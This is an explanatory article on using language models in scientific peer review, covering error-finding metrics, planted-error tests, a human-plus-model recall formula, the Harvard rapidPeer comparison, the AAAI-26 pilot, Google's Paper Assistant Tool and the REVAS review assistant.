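# Language-model reviewers and the human checking of experiments

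## What model reviewers do and how their work is measured

In peer review, journals and conferences ask researchers to examine other researchers' work before publishing it. Reviewers judge whether a study is new and important, and they should also notice when it is wrong. In the last few years, researchers have begun to hand parts of this job to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from very large collections of text. A model reviewer is a language-model system that reads a paper, its code or its data and reports faults or gives a judgement.

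Much of the demand for model reviewers comes from the volume of submissions. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Some venues, including the machine-learning journal TMLR, now use models to look for flaws in submissions.

How this affects the number of errors that get through is less clear. A person with a good tool may find faults that they would have missed alone. But they may also read less carefully because the tool has already checked the paper, and then the errors they no longer look for will get through unless the tool caught them.

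### What each kind of tool can see

The tools differ most in their inputs. A tool that reviews papers gets the manuscript, usually as a PDF. It can catch a formula that does not follow from the line above it, a table that contradicts the text, or a conclusion that the reported numbers do not support. It cannot reliably catch an analysis that differs from the paper's description of it, because it receives only the description.

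A code critic reads a program, or only the lines that a programmer has just changed. Suppose a study fits a statistical model to one group of patients and claims to test it on another, but the script lets some patients into both groups. The manuscript will look sound because the error is in a single line of code, which a code critic may well find. However, the critic cannot tell from the code alone whether this version of the script produced the published table.

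A reproduction checker gets the code, the data and the results of a run. It runs the code on the data and compares the output with the numbers in the paper, which researchers call computational reproduction. This tests whether the numbers can be reproduced, not whether they are correct. In the patient example, the rerun could match the paper to the last decimal because the faulty script would make the same mistake again.

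Which review tools can be used depends on what researchers release. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out research tasks with some autonomy. They found public code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces (logs of what the program did). A code critic could therefore examine most of these systems, but a reproduction checker would often struggle to tell a wrong result from random variation. The survey covers software that does research, so the rates for ordinary papers may be higher or lower.

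### One pipeline, step by step

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical paper reviewer, the Correctness Checker, built with OpenAI's GPT-5 to count mistakes in published AI papers. Its instructions restrict it to objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid derivations and contradictions between claims and results. It may not assess novelty, writing quality or the choice of experimental design.

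A first call to GPT-5 takes the paper as a PDF and drafts a list of findings, where a finding is one specific fault that a reviewer claims to have found. A second call rechecks each finding, deletes those that look mistaken, and marks as substantive any remaining finding that could change the paper's results, alter how a reader interprets them or cause real confusion. A smaller model sorts the findings by where they occur (a table or figure, a formula, a cross-reference, the running text), and a last component proposes a correction, or returns "No immediate fix" if the repair would require substantial rewriting.

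In one case, the checker flagged a 2018 paper on word embeddings (numerical representations of words) for describing a dataset as containing 30 million pairs. It gave the page and paragraph and put the true size at about 0.3 million, and a human expert confirmed the finding. The pipeline had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from GPT-5's training. A paper reviewer can therefore sometimes use facts from outside the manuscript, but a person checking such a finding has to look up the fact independently.

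The second pass determines how many wrong findings reach the report's reader, but it can also delete correct ones. When the same model does both passes, the misreading that produced a wrong finding may also lead the model to keep it.

The wording of the prompt also affects how well a model finds errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 struggled to find the flaws in 13 short papers when asked for a general review, but did better when asked to look for errors. The paper compares this to human reviewers, who can assess each criterion less well when they have to judge several at once.

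### Scoring the findings

Suppose a paper contains ten errors and a tool returns eight findings, six of them real. Its recall, the share of the paper's errors that it finds, is six in ten. Its precision, the share of its findings that are real errors, is six in eight. The other two findings are false alarms.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone can check the findings one by one. Bianchi and colleagues did this for 316 findings in 60 published papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Measuring recall requires knowing every error in a paper, and nobody knows that for a real paper. Experimenters therefore usually insert known mistakes, called planted errors, into a sound paper or program. The same team made three copies of each of five papers they had co-written and put six errors into every copy. The checker's recall on these 90 errors was 60%, averaged over three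 runs.

Both figures depend on choices that aren't clear from the numbers alone. The checker's own developers confirmed the 263 mistakes, and human judgement is fallible anyway. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of a model-based agent with a human audit on 340 statistical claims. The two agreed on 86%, and a third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. Precision also gives a wrong cross-reference the same weight as an invalid proof. The human experts rated only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive.

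Recall rises with the number of guesses. In the FLAWS test, where each paper held one planted error, GPT-5 had the right passage among its top three candidates 19.2% of the time and among its top ten 39.1% of the time. However, a person using the longer list has to check ten passages per paper instead of three.

Experimenters usually put several errors into one copy to save money, but a glaring error might make a tool less likely to catch a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested this. Detection of an error was 4.9 percentage points lower when a neighbouring error was blatant rather than clear, with a 95% interval from 11.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher. The study therefore does not firmly establish an effect, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

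None of these scores measures how the report affects the person who reads it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself, as when a reviewer skips the statistics because the tool reported nothing there. Anchoring is the tendency to search mainly where a first suggestion points and neglect the rest. Even a sceptical reviewer can be anchored if they carefully test all five passages the tool flagged but never open the appendix.

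Anchoring is hard to separate from the benefit developers hope for. Xi and colleagues want models to highlight suspect passages so that reviewers can concentrate their limited time there, which leaves less time for other passages. The organisers of the Alignment journal, which covers research on making AI systems behave as people intend, plan to give reviewers a model's report only after they have filed an initial report. This keeps the model from influencing the first reading, but gives up any time the tool might have saved on it.

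### How many errors people find unaided

Human reviewers catch fewer errors than most journal readers would guess. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* summarises three trials in which journals sent reviewers manuscripts with known faults, and reviewers found on average between about 25% and 33% of them. In one trial, 221 reviewers found an average of two of eight inserted weaknesses, and 16% found none. In another, 203 reviewers found on average roughly a third of ten major errors, and 68% did not notice that the conclusions did not follow from the results. In the third, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors before any training, and short training packages helped only modestly.

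A conference experiment gave a far lower figure. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the design in slides for *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), a session at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Between 2022 and 2024, his team wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a contribution that the paper claimed as central. All three errors were in the main text, so reviewers could have caught them without reading the appendices. The team worked with the program chairs of a leading AI conference to put the variants through its review process, and collected 79 reviews. Kim and colleagues note in their account of earlier work that only one of the 79 identified an inserted flaw.

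What the other reviewers did is less certain. *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025) reports from a talk by Shah that 54 reviewers made no comment on the faulty section, 19 thought it sound and one wrote that it looked fishy. These counts add up to 74, and the article ties them to the most blatant of the three errors, so they are a rough guide at best. If they are roughly right, most reviewers passed over the argument rather than examining it and misjudging it.

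One in 79 is about 1.3%, with a standard 95% interval that reaches to about 7%. The bigger uncertainty comes from having only three errors, all in versions of one paper, and Shah's slides list generalisability as an important limitation. The conference reviewers also had a single error to find, while the journal reviewers had eight or more chances to notice something. So 1.3% is a poor estimate of human recall in general, but it does show that a serious error in a central claim can get past nearly every reviewer.

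Shah's team also gave the variants to GPT-4, a model from 2023. It consistently identified one of the three errors, never found the second, and found the third only sometimes, after the experimenters had steered it. A reviewer who did not already suspect the error could not have given that help.

### A person and a model together

Two reviewers who each find 30% of the errors will together find between 30% and 60%, depending on how many of the same errors they find, and 51% if they find errors independently. Much the same is true of a person and a model, except that the person usually sees the model's findings, which may change how the person reads.

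Let $h$ be the person's recall when working alone and $m$ the model's recall. Let $a$ be the share of the model's true findings that the person accepts. Finally, let $h'$ be the person's recall on the errors that the model missed, with the model's report in hand. The model finds a share $m$ of all the errors, and $a \cdot m$ survives the person's judgement. That leaves a share $1-m$ that the model missed, of which the person finds $h'$. Joint recall is the sum:

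$$R = a \cdot m + (1-m) \cdot h'$$

This treats a true finding that the person rejects as lost.

Suppose a person working alone finds 40% of errors ($h=0.4$), a model finds 60% ($m=0.6$), and the person accepts every true finding from the model ($a=1$). If the person still searches the whole paper as carefully as before, and the model's misses are no harder for people to find than other errors, then $h'$ is also 0.4 and the pair finds 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76 of the errors. If the person searches less carefully and $h'$ falls to 0.1, the pair finds 0.64, which is still much better than the person alone. But with a weaker model ($m=0.3$) and the same $h'=0.1$, the pair finds 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, which is less than the 0.4 the person finds alone.

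The break-even point, where the tool neither helps nor harms, comes from setting $R$ equal to $h$. Then $a \cdot m + h' - m \cdot h' = h$, and collecting the terms in $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{h-h'}{a-h'}$$

provided that $a$ is larger than $h'$. For the relaxed reviewer above this is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so a model with a recall of 0.3 falls just short. The recall a model needs climbs quickly once people start to reject true findings:

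| Person's recall on the model's misses ($h'$) | Break-even $m$ if $a=1$ | Break-even $m$ if $a=0.7$ | Break-even $m$ if $a=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

*Model recall needed to match a person who finds 40% of errors alone.*

There are two quite different reasons why $h'$ might be low. The person may be searching less, or the model may have missed the errors that people also find hard. To separate them, let $v$ be the share of the model's catches that the person would have found alone, and $u$ the share of the model's misses that the person would have found alone. Then $h = m \cdot v + (1-m) \cdot u$, and subtracting this from joint recall gives

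$$R - h = m(a-v) - (1-m)(u-h')$$

The first term is what the person gains from the model's findings, and the second is what they lose by searching less. Shared blind spots raise $v$ and lower $u$. They can reduce the gain to zero, but they cannot by themselves make the pair do worse than the person alone, as long as the person accepts at least as many of the model's true findings as they would have made unaided. With $h=0.4$ and $m=0.6$, a model that catches everything the person catches still brings the pair to 0.6. The drop to 0.37 in the earlier example therefore happens only if the person has stopped searching properly.

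False alarms affect the formula's result even though it has no term for them. A reviewer who spends time refuting a false alarm has less time for the rest of the paper, which lowers $h'$. After refuting several in a row, the reviewer may also dismiss a true finding, which lowers $a$.

The numbers in these examples are illustrative but plausible. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the systems tested caught between 30 and 71 of them, a range that includes both values of $m$ used above. The journal trials put $h$ nearer 0.3 than 0.4, which makes it easier for the tool to break even. With $h=0.3$, $h'=0.1$ and full acceptance, the break-even value of $m$ falls to 0.22. A mediocre tool can harm careful checkers most, and it can do almost no harm when $h$ is as low as the 1.3% in the conference experiment.

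Planted-error tests can estimate $m$, and also $h$ when people take the tests without help. Measuring $a$ and $h'$ requires observing what people do when they have a model's report.

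## The case for giving most reviewing to models

If people search less carefully once they have a model's report, one answer is to have models do most of the reviewing and keep people for hard cases and the final decision. Supporters argue that models now write better reviews than human experts do, and that researchers produce more than people can check. This view is fairly new. Until late 2026, most studies concluded that models should only supplement human reviewers. The AI conference AAAI used them this way in its 2026 round, adding one labelled model review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

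### The Harvard comparison

The main evidence on quality comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). To compare a model with human reviewers working under good conditions, King and Worthington used reviews from rapidPeer, a service that gives academics feedback on drafts before they submit to a journal. Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science developed the service. Gary King directs the institute, and Steven Worthington is its director of data science.

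Experts in the field choose each rapidPeer reviewer from a university other than the author's. The service pays reviewers well and tells them that good work will probably bring another paid review or a chance to submit a paper of their own. Reviewers read the whole manuscript without knowing who wrote it, and write at least one and a half to two pages of suggestions. They do not have to decide whether a journal should publish it. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high. Former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

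The sample was every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, reviewed each manuscript twice. For the "matched" review, it had the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. For the "tuned" review, it had a purpose-written prompt and web access, and it ran an average of 12.4 searches. According to a Chinese account, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), the prompt instructed Claude to look for earlier work the authors had missed, cite only papers it had found in a search, and begin with the two or three most important problems.

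*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) used GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, OpenAI, as its main judge. GPT-5.5 first selected which of seven areas applied to a manuscript, so that a paper without figures would not lose points for them. It then ranked the human and AI reviews overall and within each area, and scored each review from 0 to 10. Every comparison ran in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 ranked it higher both times.

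With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the tuned reviews won 132 of 134 overall comparisons with human reviews, and the other two had no consistent winner. The matched reviews won all 134, according to another Chinese report, 字母榜's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026). By area, the tuned reviews won every decided comparison on methods, weaknesses and sources, 99% on figures and tables, and 92% each on theory, framing and communication. Web access explains much of the result on sources, where Claude won only 62% without it. Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten pairs without knowing which review was which, and chose Claude's in 26 of 30 judgments.

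| Measure | Human reviews | Claude's reviews | Version of Claude's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score overall (0–10) | 6.0 | 8.7 | tuned |
| Mean score on sources | 4.73 | 9.55 | tuned |
| Mean score on figures and tables | 2.95 | 7.57 | tuned |
| Checked claims that the manuscript contradicts | 15.9% | 5.5% | matched |
| Reviews with at least one such claim | 64.2% | 37.1% | matched |

*Scores and error rates in King and Worthington's comparison, as 新智元 reports them.*

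The last two rows come from a separate accuracy audit. King and Worthington split the reviews into single claims and had a model compare each one with the manuscript. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, for example if a reviewer said there were no robustness checks but section 5 reported them. The model marked as wrong 152 of 956 human assessments and 57 of Claude's 1,039. People rechecked 90 of these verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly faulted Claude. The tuned reviews also cited 651 papers with a standard identifier, all of which exist.

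### What journals would do with it

*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) describes one of several policy choices that King and Worthington lay out. A journal publishes an official review prompt. Authors run it on their draft, revise, and submit the final AI review with a letter explaining where they disagree with it. The editor reads both alongside a second AI review, generated with a private prompt, and calls in human reviewers for hard cases. The private prompt makes it harder for authors to tailor a paper to the published one.

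A more radical option is to end routine human review, so that people only make the editorial decision and occasionally give expert advice. King and Worthington think such changes could improve speed and quality and reduce hostile exchanges between authors and reviewers. They also worry that heavy use of AI could narrow the range of research perspectives and concentrate influence in a few companies. They did not measure any of these effects.

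Even sympathetic readers tend to want people to keep a role in reviewing. According to 字母榜, Yiqing Xu, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks experts should stay involved but no longer need to write 1,500-word reports themselves. Turner accepts the result for reviews meant to improve a paper, but wants an accountable person to decide what a journal publishes. The Harvard study did not test publication decisions, and rapidPeer does not ask its reviewers to make them.

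### More work than people can check

The growth in submissions would be some reason to give reviewing to models even if they were no better at it than people. Submissions to ICML have nearly quadrupled since 2023. AAAI received nearly 29,000 for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared, and the newsletter Scalene points out that the journal's numbers of editors and reviewers have not grown to match. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a 2026 paper in *Management Science*, argues that if reviewing capacity stays fixed, journals have to accept longer delays or lower their standards.

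But reviewing capacity can grow. AAAI's programme committee, which oversees its reviewing, tripled to 28,000 members while submissions only doubled, so the number of members per paper rose, but the conference probably ran short of experienced reviewers. Verma notes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors already do much of the reviewing, unpaid, and a conference that triples its committee in a year must recruit many people who have reviewed little. The volume argument is therefore strongest when it compares a model with the last reviewer a conference could recruit, who may be far less careful than rapidPeer's paid experts.

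If a firm's developers use AI to propose twice as many code changes, and the share that the firm later reverses does not rise, that is only weak evidence that checking has kept up, because programmers reverse a change when somebody notices a problem. Users of commercial software complain when it breaks, but a research script with a subtle mistake may print a wrong number that nobody questions.

Volume alone also does not show that models should replace people. *Fighting Fire with Fire* starts from the same shortage but proposes a workflow that keeps human reviewers and has journals govern the use of AI. Supporters of replacement therefore also need the argument about quality.

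### Preferred reviews and found errors

One worry about the Harvard result is that GPT-5.5 may have rated Claude's reviews higher just because of their style. Models can show self-preference, the tendency to rate machine-written text above comparable human text. King and Worthington tested this by having Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style while keeping their points. The rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87.

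新智元 summarises other checks. Claude won all 44 comparisons in which the two reviews were of similar length, and all 28 in a test limited to highly rated human reviews. When Claude and GPT models swapped the roles of reviewer and judge over 416 comparisons, AI reviews won more than 90% whichever model judged. Without web access, Claude scored nearly the same on papers from 2022 or earlier (8.2), whose published versions it might have seen in training, as on papers from 2025 and 2026 (8.1).

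These checks make it hard to explain the result by style or length, but they are less informative about content. If GPT-5.5 favours the kinds of points that models tend to make, neither rewriting a human reviewer's points in Claude's style nor swapping one model for the other would reveal it.

The human editors are the best protection against that, but there were only three. If their 30 judgments were independent, a 95% interval for Claude's share would run from about 70% to 95%, still a clear win. However, the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a criticism sounded useful but not whether it was right. They agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with each other (80%), which 新智元 finds telling. But GPT-5.5 almost always chose Claude, so the 87% almost certainly reflects the same 26 out of 30 votes for Claude.

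*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects further objections from other researchers. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. A model also chose the dimensions on which the judge compared the reviews, and nobody measured how closely people's choices would have matched. Erz still credits King and Worthington with careful checks and agrees that models are excellent at reviewing papers.

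A judge that scores seven areas will give higher scores to reviews that cover all seven. Many human reviews did not mention the figures, which helps explain their average score of 2.95 in that area. A specialist who spent two pages on one fatal flaw in the analysis would score badly, even if nobody else had seen the flaw.

None of the study's measures counts how many of a paper's errors a review finds. The accuracy audit comes closest, but it checks the reviews for false statements, which is closer to measuring precision than recall. A review could contain no false statements and still miss the mistake that invalidates the paper. Nearly all the reviewers in Shah's conference experiment missed such a mistake.

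A thorough review may also focus on unexpected parts of a paper. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Jiang, 2026) examined 2,000 papers from four AI conferences and found that the latest GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human reviewers. The models' criticisms often concerned fine technical details that were not central to the paper. This could help find errors, since hardly anyone else reads those pages, but it wastes authors' time if the details do not affect the result.

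### Criticisms rated one at a time

A study from earlier in the year comes closer to testing whether the criticisms are true and important. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists judged whether a criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and then whether it had enough evidence behind it.

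On a composite of the three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models were statistically indistinguishable from that reviewer, and all three scored higher than the lowest-rated human on every dimension. These results strongly support the view that a model can replace at least the weakest reviewer on a panel. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well evidenced.

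The models may have benefited from a limit of five criticisms per paper. The average human review contained 8.8, including many small points that can lower an average score. The advantage disappears on whole reviews, where GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to the study's project page at Carnegie Mellon University.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also found 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not share. Three of these weaknesses caused most of the incorrect criticisms: the models often did not know a subfield's methodological conventions, lost track of material spread over long papers and supplementary files, and exaggerated minor issues.

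The first of these may help explain why the two studies disagree about accuracy. If a model objects to a method that everyone in the subfield accepts, the model is wrong, but the manuscript may not contradict it. An expert would mark that criticism as incorrect, while the Harvard audit would not count it as an error. Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than the models the scientists rated, and the Harvard audit compared it with all the human reviews instead of the best one for each paper. So the gap could reflect real progress, a more lenient test or an easier comparison, and neither study can separate these explanations.

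How much a journal would lose by replacing human reviewers with models depends on how many it replaces. A single model raised 27.1% of the points a given human reviewer had raised, about as many as a second human did (25.8%), and roughly a quarter of the models' points had no human counterpart. Replacing one of three human reviewers with a model might therefore widen what the panel covers. Replacing all three is riskier because models overlap more with each other than humans do. On a separate measure, pairs of models overlapped 21.0% of the time and pairs of humans 3.1%. Kim, Yoon and colleagues therefore warn against panels made up of models and call the tools complements to human reviewers.

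King and Worthington acknowledge that two other comparisons from 2026 had opposing results. In one, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open*. In the other, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which came from models, and rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The first study compared the substance of the reviews and the second used editors' ratings, so both results could be true of the same set of reviews. Neither study shows which reviewers caught more mistakes.

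How people use the models also matters. According to 字母榜, the editors of *Organization Science* published an analysis of more than 10,000 reviews in April 2026 and found that reports with heavy AI use were harder to read and covered a narrower range of issues. Those reviewers had used whatever tools and prompts they liked. King and Worthington ran a strong model at its highest reasoning setting with careful instructions, so a journal that just let its reviewers hand over the job should not expect the same results.

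### What evidence would settle it

King and Worthington say that their results may not extend beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences, and that they did not track whether authors' revisions improved the papers. For a more direct test, researchers could plant errors in similar manuscripts and give the manuscripts to paid experts and to a current model. Some errors should be ones that only a specialist would recognise, since the 45 scientists found the models weakest on those. If the model found clearly more errors than the experts across several fields, without many more false alarms, the case for replacing unaided reviewers would be very strong.

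Replacement also has to beat a person working with the model. In the terms used earlier, a model alone finds a share $m$ of the errors. Adding a person changes that by

$$(1-m)\,h' - m\,(1-a)$$

A person checking a model's review adds the errors they find among the model's misses and loses the true findings they wrongly reject. Suppose the model finds 60% of errors, and the person finds a tenth of the rest and accepts 90% of the model's true findings. The person then adds 4 percentage points and loses 6, so the model would do better alone. If the person found a quarter of the missed errors instead, they would add 10 points and still lose 6, which would justify keeping them. This calculation leaves out the benefit of having a person remove the model's false alarms. Supporters of replacement therefore need experiments in which human reviewers, working with a good model's report, find almost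 nothing that the model missed and remove few of its false alarms.

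## The case for models as assistants to human reviewers

Many researchers think people find a good deal that models miss, and that journals should therefore keep their human reviewers and add a model's report. The model contributes findings, and people decide which ones are true, how much they matter and whether to accept the paper.

The usual argument is that models and people are good at different things. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) found that models were good at checking facts and covering the literature but weak at judging whether a method was new. In *Position*, Wei, Holt and colleagues (2025) want models to take over structured and repetitive checks so that experts have more time for difficult scientific judgements. They think automatic reviewers still miss too much faulty reasoning to be the sole gatekeepers.

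Better models could weaken both arguments. Accountability is a more durable reason to keep human reviewers, because a rejection can damage an author's career and somebody has to answer for it.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest deployment so far was at AAAI's 2026 conference, which reviewed papers between August and November 2025. When AAAI (2025) announced the pilot, it promised that models would not replace reviewers, score papers or decide on acceptance.

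Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system, which ran on GPT-5. Software first converted each PDF into structured text, because in early tests the model had misread equations and tables. GPT-5 then worked through five stages, with the results of earlier stages available at each one:

- **Story:** the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim.
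- **Presentation:** clarity and organisation.
- **Evaluations:** the datasets, comparisons and statistics. GPT-5 could write and run Python code here.
- **Correctness:** equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, again with Python.
- **Significance:** how the work compares with published research, which GPT-5 looked up with a web search.

GPT-5 then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper and revised it. It could use Python to test a calculation, but it could not rerun a study because its only input was the anonymous PDF, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). A smaller model screened the finished reviews for problems such as offensive language or revealed identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The smaller model never saw the paper, so it could not catch a mistaken criticism.

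The system reviewed all 22,977 papers in under a day, for less than $1 each. The labelled reviews gave no scores or recommendations, and each appeared alongside at least two human reviews.

### What participants thought of the AI reviews

Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to +2. AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria that the survey applied to both kinds of review, and human reviews did better on three. The table shows eight of the nine.

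| Criterion | Better-rated reviews | Difference in mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | AI | 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors in the review | Human | 0.22 |
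| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

*Ratings of AI and human reviews in the AAAI-26 survey.*

These averages pool responses from authors, reviewers and chairs, but authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews and only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher than the others about reviews of their own papers, the averages overstate how well AI reviews compare with human ones. The survey was also voluntary, and the 2,009 responses about AI reviews cover at most 9% of the AI reviews.

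Other questions concerned only the AI reviews. Of all respondents, 53.9% found them useful and 20.2% did not, while 61.5% expected them to be useful in future and 14.5% did not. Although 57.8% said they had gone in expecting the reviews to be useful, 55.6% said the reviews showed abilities they had not expected from AI.

The answers from reviewers and chairs fit the view of models as assistants well. Among them, 46.6% said the AI review had found concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Authors were divided on whether it raised important points that the human reviews had left out, with 34.4% agreeing and 37.6% disagreeing. In written comments, people complained most often about poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance, and also about nitpicking and excessive length.

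However, only 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. Perhaps most of the new concerns were too small to matter, or people had already made up their minds. The survey does not show whether reviewers checked a criticism and found it minor or simply ignored it.

### AAAI's test with planted errors

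Biswas and colleagues also tested how many errors the system finds. They used GPT-5.4 to plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, with one error in each copy. They then compared the full system with a single prompt asking for a review. A model judged whether each review had identified the planted error.

The full system found 63.9% of the errors, and the single prompt found 42.9%. The gain was largest for errors in a paper's story, where recall rose from 35% to 67%. For correctness errors, recall rose from 61% to 76%, but the correctness stage on its own reached only 69%, which was not a statistically clear improvement. Later stages sometimes lost findings. The significance stage caught 53% of the errors in its area, but recall fell to 45% in the final reviews.

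Many of the planted errors were too trivial to be a good test. Two people inspected a sample of 35 and agreed that 22 were real errors that a reviewer should mention and that nine were too minor. The results for correctness are more reliable, since both people accepted six of the seven correctness errors they saw. The test shows that a staged system finds more errors than a plain prompt. It does not show how much the system adds to a human review, because it had no human reviewers for comparison and did not count false alarms.

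### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) gives authors feedback before they submit a paper, and reviewers never see the feedback. As Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, one model divides the paper into segments by theme and assigns more computing to the difficult ones. Other models check each segment, with the whole paper as context. A last model merges their reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to catch invented papers or theorems.

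Jayaram and colleagues give an example of why they avoided the simpler approach of running a model many times and collecting everything it finds. If each run lists ten possible issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, somebody has to read about 100 issues from ten runs to find one such error.

They tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, a collection of papers whose mistakes had led to corrections or retractions. The papers contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) with a single call, and PAT, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper the single call accepted a false claim about dual Banach spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

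These were real, published errors, which makes the result more convincing than one from planted errors. But the sample is small and covers only the kind of error that PAT specialises in. Jayaram and colleagues also report no false-alarm rate. The corrections were public, so the models might have seen some of them in training.

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that nearly all the authors would have caught their mistakes if they had used PAT. That conclusion is too strong, because an author also has to recognise the true finding among the others and accept it.

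Google offered PAT to authors at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, in November 2025 and at ICML in January 2026. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions using an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so the 89.7% figure does not apply to the version these authors received.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
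| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found theory gaps that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of PAT | not reported | 31% |

*Survey results as Jayaram and colleagues report them.*

The helpfulness figure for ICML is uncertain. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, puts it at 73.3%, from 869 responses. It gives the same figures for theory gaps (35.4%) and new experiments (31%), but specifies that the first covers only respondents whose papers had theory and the second only those whose papers had experiments. The programme included about 4,500 ICML papers, so the responses covered fewer than one in five.

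At both conferences, more than a third of respondents did not describe PAT's feedback as mostly factual, yet nearly all respondents said they would use it again. Authors may find one real bug worth several mistaken criticisms, especially when they know the paper well enough to dismiss the mistakes quickly.

### REVAS and feedback on the review itself

REVAS helps reviewers without criticising the paper for them. TU Darmstadt and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, developed it. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, began trying it in March 2026. A reviewer reads the paper, drafts a review and can then paste the section on weaknesses into REVAS, which never receives the paper.

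According to ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), the first version of REVAS checked whether reviewers' comments were specific, verifiable, helpful and possible to act on. Since May the tool has also looked for ten common reviewing habits that the guidelines discourage, such as dismissing a method because it is too simple. It does not suggest criticisms or scores, and reviewers can ignore its advice.

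In March, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and by its own measure the reviews improved after editing. That improvement may only mean that the reviewers learned what REVAS rewards. ACL Rolling Review plans a better test, which will examine whether authors complain less about the quality of the reviews they receive.

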